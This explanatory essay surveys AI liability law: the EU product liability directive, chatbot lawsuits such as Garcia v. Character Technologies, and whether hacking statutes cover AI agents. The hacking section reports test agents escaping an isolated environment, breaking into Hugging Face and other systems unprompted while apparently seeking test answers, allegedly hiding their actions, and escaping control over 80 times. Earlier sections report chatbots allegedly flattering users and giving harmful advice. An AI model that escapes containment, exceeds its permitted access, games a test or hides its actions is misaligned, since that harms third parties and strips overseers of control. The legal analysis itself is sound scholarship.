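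| Damaged property | Private items, above a threshold of 500 ECU (the euro's forerunner) | Anything not used exclusively for work, with no threshold |
| Lost data | Not mentioned | Covered unless used for professional purposes |
| Evidence held by the maker | No rule | Maker must disclose it once a claim is plausible |
| Burden of proof | On the claimant | On the claimant, but courts presume a defect or its effect in several situations |
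| Defects that arise after sale | Maker not liable | Maker liable for software and updates under its control |

The new directive still treats information differently from software. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a notice of the directive's publication, a passage in its preamble counts developers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A chatbot's answer is information, but producing answers is also the software's purpose. Courts will probably treat a dangerous answer as a failure of the software, because a chatbot composes advice for one person's situation, unlike an e-book, whose words are fixed in advance. Defendants could cite the horseradish ruling to argue the opposite.

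Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's new product liability directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after 8 December. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left a product launched on that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected the date in May. A chatbot already on sale stays under the 1985 rules, which leave it unclear whether software counts as a product. Courts will have to decide when a new version counts as a new product. A complete replacement of the underlying model probably does, and a small fix probably does not.

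### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

The best-known American ruling concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to the app and believed he was in love with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after his last exchange with the chatbot. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

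In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided whether the case could go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

The company behind Character.AI argued that its app was a service, not a product. Florida's strict liability rule lists examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. American courts had refused to treat the ideas in games and films as products, including in a case about a player who stabbed a boy. But in 2022 a Florida judge held that the Lyft app was a product, in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. Judge Conway likewise held that the Character.AI app is a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of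 age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas or expressions.

This line between design and expression is hard to draw for a chatbot. Garcia objects that the characters stutter, type "Uhm" and insist that they are real people. The company designed them to behave like this, but they do it entirely in words.

Conway also had to decide whether the company owed Setzer a duty of care. Garcia argued that the company's control over the app created a special relationship with him, like a hospital's with a confined patient, but cited no authority. Conway relied on a broader Florida rule, under which anyone who creates and can control a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the claims for negligence, product liability and failure to warn proceed.

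Google had to stay in the case too. Garcia alleged that Google supplied the model behind the app and computing services essential to it. If so, Google might be liable as the maker of a defective component, as a tyre company can be liable for a crash caused by a defective tyre.

That part of the ruling became important on 12 October 2026, when Character Technologies announced that it was bankrupt. The parties had already settled, before a trial or an appeal. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million against an opening bid of $20 million. According to the article, the company blamed high development costs. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a public statement in which the company mentioned "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Nobody has shown that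 the lawsuits caused the collapse. Anyone with an unpaid claim must now seek payment alongside the other creditors, and a solvent component maker may be the only defendant worth suing.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which limits the power of American governments and courts to penalise speech. The company had many precedents to cite. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, sets out its argument that courts routinely dismiss suits blaming media for a suicide or a killing.

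A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so the company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had let challenge a sales ban on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model communicate ideas as a game does. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in 2024 whether a platform that lets a language model remove "hateful" posts is still making an expressive choice of its own.

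In its summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE calls the court's analysis of whether chatbot output is speech cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses the court's words "at this stage", which leave room for a different answer later.

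The critics are probably right that a chatbot's output is speech, at least from the user's side, because people read it for its meaning. But that would not end a case like Garcia's. A doctor's advice is speech too, and patients can still sue for malpractice. A rule that makes a company check its users' ages barely restricts what the chatbot may say. The free-speech defence should be strongest against a claim that a character expressed a dark idea in a story, and weakest against a claim that an app gave a false instruction to someone who relied on it.

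### Is the company only a host?

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, after a New York court had treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages. It bars courts from treating these services as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". This is why Americans generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. A service loses this protection for content it helped create, because the law counts anyone responsible for content "in whole or in part" as a provider of it.

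To use Section 230, a chatbot company would have to argue that its answers come from somebody else, either because the model only recombines text that other people wrote or because it follows the user's prompts. Neither argument is convincing, because the company trains the model to answer in a particular style and the model produces sentences that no third party wrote. The defence is stronger when an AI search tool reproduces a passage from a website. Character.AI is a mixed case, because users write the descriptions of many characters, but Garcia alleges that the company's programming and training data shape the conversations far more.

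Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. *Garcia* is not one of those rulings, since Conway decided it on other grounds. A company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected speech can hardly attribute them to someone else for a Section 230 defence. Character Technologies avoided this contradiction by relying on listeners' rights, although the post on Goldman's blog raises the question of what role that leaves for the company.

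### The claims against OpenAI

Most of the newer cases concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. Stan counted more than 20 pending suits in June 2026, when Florida became the first state to sue. Florida alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and it seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

On 14 October, eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI, representing Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' main charge is deception, because OpenAI allegedly promised safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and designing models that flatter users to keep them engaged. Because a deception claim concerns what the company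 told the public, the states may not have to settle whether ChatGPT is a product or prove that it caused a particular death. But states sue for penalties and changes in conduct more than for compensation for bereaved families.

Families and users are suing separately. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of them, announced new cases in San Francisco that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts have grouped many of the earlier suits into a single proceeding, so one judge's rulings may affect many claims.

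OpenAI's defence is clearest in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow whose husband died in the shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it had no way of knowing the gunman's intentions and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has also had to answer a free-speech argument.

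The foreseeability defence is stronger here than it was in *Garcia*. Setzer used the app, and his mother alleges that its makers knew how strongly people can respond to such a chatbot. The people shot at the university had no connection with ChatGPT, and the gunman chose to commit the crime. American law seldom requires anyone to control a stranger's behaviour. The main exceptions depend on a relationship or on specific knowledge, as when a therapist learns that a patient intends to kill a particular person. OpenAI's defence depends heavily on what the gunman typed. It is probably right if the messages were vague, but it will be much harder to argue that nobody could have known if they described an attack and the company's own systems flagged them.

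### What is a defect when the answers vary?

Unlike a cracked wheel, which stays cracked while engineers examine it, a chatbot can give a sound answer one day and a dangerous answer to the same question the next, because it usually generates its words partly at random.

Suppose a health chatbot answers a million questions a day and ten of the answers are dangerously wrong. Courts treat an exploding bottle as defective however careful the factory was, and by that reasoning all ten answers are defective. Courts judge a product's design more leniently. In many American states the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, and the maker could reply that every known design makes some mistakes. California also lets claimants argue that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

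The comparison with the bottle works best when a system drops a safeguard that it normally has. If a chatbot nearly always tells people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance and once fails to, that answer falls short of the maker's own standard. The design test is fairer when the system misses a diagnosis that a careful doctor might also miss, because the maker would otherwise be liable for harm that comes from the ordinary uncertainty of medicine.

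Under the EU directive, courts judge all defects by whether the product provides the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. They must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects it, and they may not find it defective merely because a better version exists. The maker is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence will seldom cover a chatbot's most common fault, making things up, because the whole industry knows that models do this.

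### Getting the evidence

A user who keeps a screenshot can prove what the chatbot answered, but not why, or how often it gives similar answers. The company holds the test results and the version of the model that was running that day. In the United States each side can demand documents from the other before trial, so an American claimant whose case isn't dismissed at the first stage has a good chance of seeing this evidence. Many European courts give claimants much less access to the other side's evidence.

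The 2024 directive narrows this difference. Once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it is less clear that a court could make the maker run the old model a thousand times to measure how often it fails.

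A court must presume that the product was defective if the maker withholds this evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any harm that typically follows from such a defect. A claimant who faces excessive difficulties because the technology is complex need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

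These rules may matter more in AI cases than the new definition of a product. But the presumption about safety rules depends on other laws being in force, and the EU has postponed a core part of its AI Act, the 2024 law that sets safety duties for AI systems. Until those duties apply, claimants can cite fewer breaches.

### Lost money and the missing directive

Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost private data. It covers financial losses that result from such harm, such as wages lost after an injury, but not purely financial losses. This matters for AI agents because they can make payments and sign contracts for their users. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses themselves. If the agent sends €5,000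 to the wrong account, the customer has to rely on national contract or negligence law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI systems. The directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. It would not have made companies strictly liable. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

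Members of the European Parliament disagreed on 22 October 2026 over the withdrawal of the AI liability directive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI, and said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

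The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin the week before. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute lists Axel Voss, a German from Kokalari's political group, among the members who see gaps, so the division is not strictly along party lines.

Under the 2024 directive, the maker of a dangerous chatbot will be liable in much the same way as the maker of a dangerous charger, so the charger is a poor example. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is better. If an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, the victim cannot claim under the directive because it is a company, and the developer may be able to show that it had not yet put the product on the market. Reviving the old proposal would not obviously help either, since its disclosure rule covered only high-risk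 systems.

Kokalari has a reasonable argument for waiting, because no court has yet applied the new directive. But the AI Act is no substitute for liability rules, because it lets regulators fine a company without giving the person harmed a right to compensation.

### One piece of bad medical advice under two laws

Some of the pending suits are about medical advice. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule on which their daughter reduced the medicine keeping her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

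An invented case makes both systems easier to follow. In January 2027 a pharmacy chain launches a health agent under its own brand. A small software firm built it on a model from an American AI company. A 58-year-old customer tells the agent that one calf hurts and she is suddenly short of breath. These can be signs of a blood clot, so the agent should send her to hospital. Instead it diagnoses a strained muscle, books a course of massages and pays €600 for them from her account. Two days later she collapses. She survives with permanent lung damage and loses €40,000 in earnings.

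If she lives in the EU, the new directive applies because the agent reached the market after 8 December 2026. The pharmacy counts as a manufacturer because its name is on the product, and the software firm counts as one because it developed the agent. If the American company's model made the agent defective, that company and whoever imported the model into the EU are also liable. She can claim the whole sum from any of them. A notice in the app that it does not give medical advice cannot exclude liability, though a court may consider it when deciding how much safety she could expect. The notice does little to lower that expectation when the agent diagnoses people and books their treatment.

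She then asks for the log of the conversation and the pharmacy's test results. If the pharmacy refuses a court's order to produce them, the court presumes a defect. If the tests show that the agent usually sends people with these symptoms to hospital, she can argue that it malfunctioned. Lasting lung damage is to be expected after a missed clot, so the court would probably presume the causal link too. The pharmacy could try to rebut this with evidence that she would have suffered the same damage anyway. If she wins, she recovers the €40,000 and whatever her country allows for pain and suffering. She cannot recover the €600 under the directive, because she lost it through the booking rather than the injury, so she needs a contract claim.

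In California she would probably sue for both negligence and product liability, and the pharmacy would deny that advice is a product. It could cite a 1991 federal appeals court ruling about two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But they distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. An agent that assesses symptoms seems closer to a chart than to a book. Her lawyers would follow *Garcia* and focus on the agent's design, above all its lack of a reliable check for emergencies.

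If a pharmacy's AI agent misdiagnoses a customer and the delay in treatment injures her, Section 230 would give the pharmacy little protection, because its own agent composed the diagnosis. California also bars a company from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously. Once she shows that the design caused her injury, California law requires the pharmacy to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. To prove causation, she has to persuade the jury that prompt treatment would more likely than not have prevented the damage. Testimony from doctors that the treatment works in seven cases out of ten would probably be enough. The jury may reduce her award if it thinks she should have called a doctor herself.

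She could win far more than in Europe, since American juries can award large sums for pain and suffering and sometimes punitive damages. But she may never reach a jury, because many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decision would not bind courts in later cases.

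## Do hacking laws written for people cover AI agents?

Lawsuits over chatbots mostly depend on whether a company was careless or its product was defective, while hacking laws depend much more on what the accused person knew or intended. That caused little trouble when there was a person behind every break-in. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to.

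### From forgery to unauthorised access

Britain had no hacking law when Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold got into Prestel, British Telecom's early online information service, in the mid-1980s. They used an engineer's password to reach Prince Philip's electronic mailbox, among other things. Prosecutors charged them under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, which punishes making a "false instrument". An instrument could be a disc, a tape or another device on which information is "recorded or stored". The prosecution argued that part of Prestel's computer became a false instrument while it briefly held and checked the password.

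A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988). The Lords held that recording or storing information means keeping it for an appreciable time, but Prestel had discarded the password almost at once. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Lane had called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act "not designed to fit them". In his view, getting into a database by a trick was not a crime, and only Parliament could make it one.

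Parliament wrote the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in technology-neutral terms. Its drafters avoided the mistake in Germany's electricity statute, which described one way of stealing current and missed the others. The 1990 Act does not define "computer", so it has worked well for machines that nobody imagined at the time. But it is neutral only about the machine. The offender must intend to get access and know that the access is unauthorised, and the drafters assumed that the offender would be a person.

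### What the American statute requires

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which expanded a narrower law of 1984. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can sue. In 1986 Congress also changed the state of mind required for unauthorised access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", because it did not want to punish people who opened somebody else's files by mistake.

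| Offence | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, taking information | Entering a computer without authorisation, or going beyond it, and obtaining information | Intends the access |
| CFAA, harmful code | Sending a program or command that damages a computer | Knows of the sending and intends the damage |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Entering without authorisation and causing damage | Intends the access, is reckless about the damage |
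| California Penal Code, section 502 | Accessing a computer, or causing access to it, without permission | Knows |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to get unauthorised access | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised |

The leading case on a program that ran out of control involved Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove that he intended to access the computers, but not that he intended to cause damage.

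### The break-ins of summer 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, with some of their safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to be almost completely cut off from the internet. The models got out on 9 July, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Two days later they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

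The models seem to have been looking for the answers to their test. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls the reported loss of data fairly benign, but also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise its own agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. The cause this time was a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that some of the models had been told that everything around them was a simulation. Meta has also disclosed an incident, and in late September Reuters reported that OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government systems.

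### Whose intention counts?

An American company can commit a federal crime through an employee who breaks the law while doing the company's work. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the OpenAI incident, and said the result would read like an indictment containing a confession. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ohm and explains why the substitution does not work in law. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no human at OpenAI directed or suggested the break-in. Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Legal experts in an Associated Press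 report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), also expected a criminal case to face an extremely high burden.

Ohm's test gives a different result for Anthropic. A human security tester who was told the target was a simulation, and believed it, would not have intended to enter a real company's computers. So even a law that treated the model's apparent beliefs as the company's own might not cover the Anthropic incidents that happened this way.

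Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors have a plausible case under the CFAA's offence of reckless damage, because running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless. They also rely on Morris, whose program spread without further instructions, and on a 2021 ruling that let a suit proceed against Porsche over a software update that allegedly damaged a car.

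This argument is incomplete because the offence requires intentional access as well as recklessness about the damage. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche deliberately sent its update to the cars. OpenAI intended its models to attack targets inside the test, so their escape looks more like an accident, though perhaps a careless one. Stretching "intentionally accesses" to cover it would leave "intentionally" with little meaning, and criminal courts are supposed to resist that kind of extension.

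The statute still works well against people who deliberately use an agent to break in. Such cases need no new legal theory, because the agent is doing what Morris's program did. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the attorney general to prioritize them.

### What a developer knows after the first break-in

Johnson also quotes Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who argues that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know what its agents might do. Kajunju thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, another one is at least "knowing".

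This is a good point, but criminal lawyers usually say that someone who knows a result may happen is reckless, and keep "knowledge" for a result that is practically certain. The difference shrinks when a company runs many tests. If one test in a thousand ends in a break-in, a company that runs 5,000 tests has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one break-in.

Courts would probably still hesitate. A construction firm may be nearly certain from its long record that a worker will die on one of its next hundred sites, but nobody would charge it with knowingly killing that worker. Kajunju's argument is therefore more useful in a civil suit, where a claimant may only have to show that a careful company would have seen the danger. The argument cannot satisfy the CFAA's requirement of intentional access, although it might satisfy the word "knowingly" in California's hacking law.

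### Amazon against Perplexity's shopping agent

In the other leading dispute, a person did direct the agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in assistant that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use its store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and section 502.

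In March 2026 a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case in which a company called Power Ventures had carried on after Facebook told it to stay away. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order. At the hearing in June, one of the judges worried about the unintended consequences of upholding it, Riley reported in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (2026).

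On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges held that this means a person or a company, while the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The browser runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, while the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

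The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which American courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's suit was civil, but the CFAA's words mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases, so Amazon's reading might have made ordinary shoppers criminals. This helps explain why the judges were more cautious than Cardozo was in the Buick case, where he extended a private-law rule that could not send anyone to prison.

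The ruling on the California claim is less convincing. Section 502 also covers a person who "causes" access, and Perplexity's servers send the instructions that the assistant follows on Amazon's site. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the California law is broader than the federal one, but the judges decided both claims with largely the same reasoning. California courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a California statute, so they could decide differently.

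The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A company that ran the browser on its own servers might well lose, but where the browser runs seems a weak basis for distinguishing lawful from unlawful conduct, since the shopper would notice no difference.

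In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's renewed attempt to keep Perplexity out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues before the lower court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed a new complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse, showing users a notice that an unauthorised agent breached conditions they had agreed to.

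The CFAA claims in the two disputes fail for opposite reasons. Perplexity's shoppers meant to enter Amazon's site, but the judges held that Perplexity had not entered it. OpenAI ran the agents, so if an agent is only a tool, OpenAI is most obviously the one using it, but it lacked the intent the law requires. The August ruling may therefore hurt OpenAI more than it helps, because it weakens the argument that the agents, and not the company, did the hacking.

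### Suing OpenAI in California

California had already restricted that argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under section 502 in San Francisco on 29 September. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused the access, and that it took data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

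Section 1714.46 removes one defence, but the nonprofit must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If internal records support that, the claim becomes serious, because OpenAI would have let its agents continue after learning that they were misbehaving. The nonprofit may have more trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, since section 502 gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data.

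California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Bot Mutiny, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*, 2026).

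Public nuisance is an old rule about obstructed roads and foul smells, and California's courts have stretched it to companies that promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta would have to persuade a judge that a break-in at one company threatened the public at large. He has pointed to the danger of agents hacking the power grid, but that has not happened. The unfair competition claim looks easier because it does not require that anybody intended a break-in. But its penalties are capped at $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would cost OpenAI at most $200,000. The total would depend largely on whether the court counts each incident or each misled customer as a violation.

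Hugging Face could also sue for negligence, citing the reduced safeguards, the remaining link to the outside and the week that passed before OpenAI noticed. But American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and the reported damage is largely copied data and the cost of investigating.

Porcaro wants to go further and treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like using explosives, for which a company is liable however careful it was. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, made a similar comparison when he told the Associated Press that the owner of a tiger is responsible for not locking its cage. The law is stricter than that, because the owner is usually liable even if the cage was locked. The comparison suits tests of hacking ability with the safeguards turned down, because few companies run them and no amount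 of care makes them entirely safe. It suits a shopping assistant much less well. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) warns that such a rule might not work and could discourage developers from releasing open models.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anybody meant to hack. Some of the people Johnson interviewed thought it could treat unauthorised hacks by AI agents as such a practice, and investigate and fine the agents' developers. But the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule.

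### Reporting duties and a bill in Congress

All the arguments about what a developer knew depend on records the developer holds. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue about whether agents that tried to hide their actions met it. Ohm told the senators that no current law requires AI companies to report hacks or misuse of their most advanced models.

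Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a bill to amend the CFAA that would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

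The developer's offence would probably have covered OpenAI, which was testing its models to find out how well they could hack. But almost any capable model can now do some hacking, so the "should have known" condition would rarely protect anyone, and guilt would depend on whether a jury thought the precautions reasonable. That test is ordinary in claims for compensation but harsh for a crime, particularly since Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. It would be fairer to keep it for civil claims and require recklessness for a conviction. The bill may not become law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

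Even under this bill, prosecutors need an operator or a developer to charge. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, objects that corporate liability does not cover agents with no owner. Someone could start an agent on rented computers, using an open model whose safeguards strangers have removed, and then disappear. Prosecutors might find only the company that published the model, and a court would have to decide whether publishing it was a failure to take reasonable precautions.
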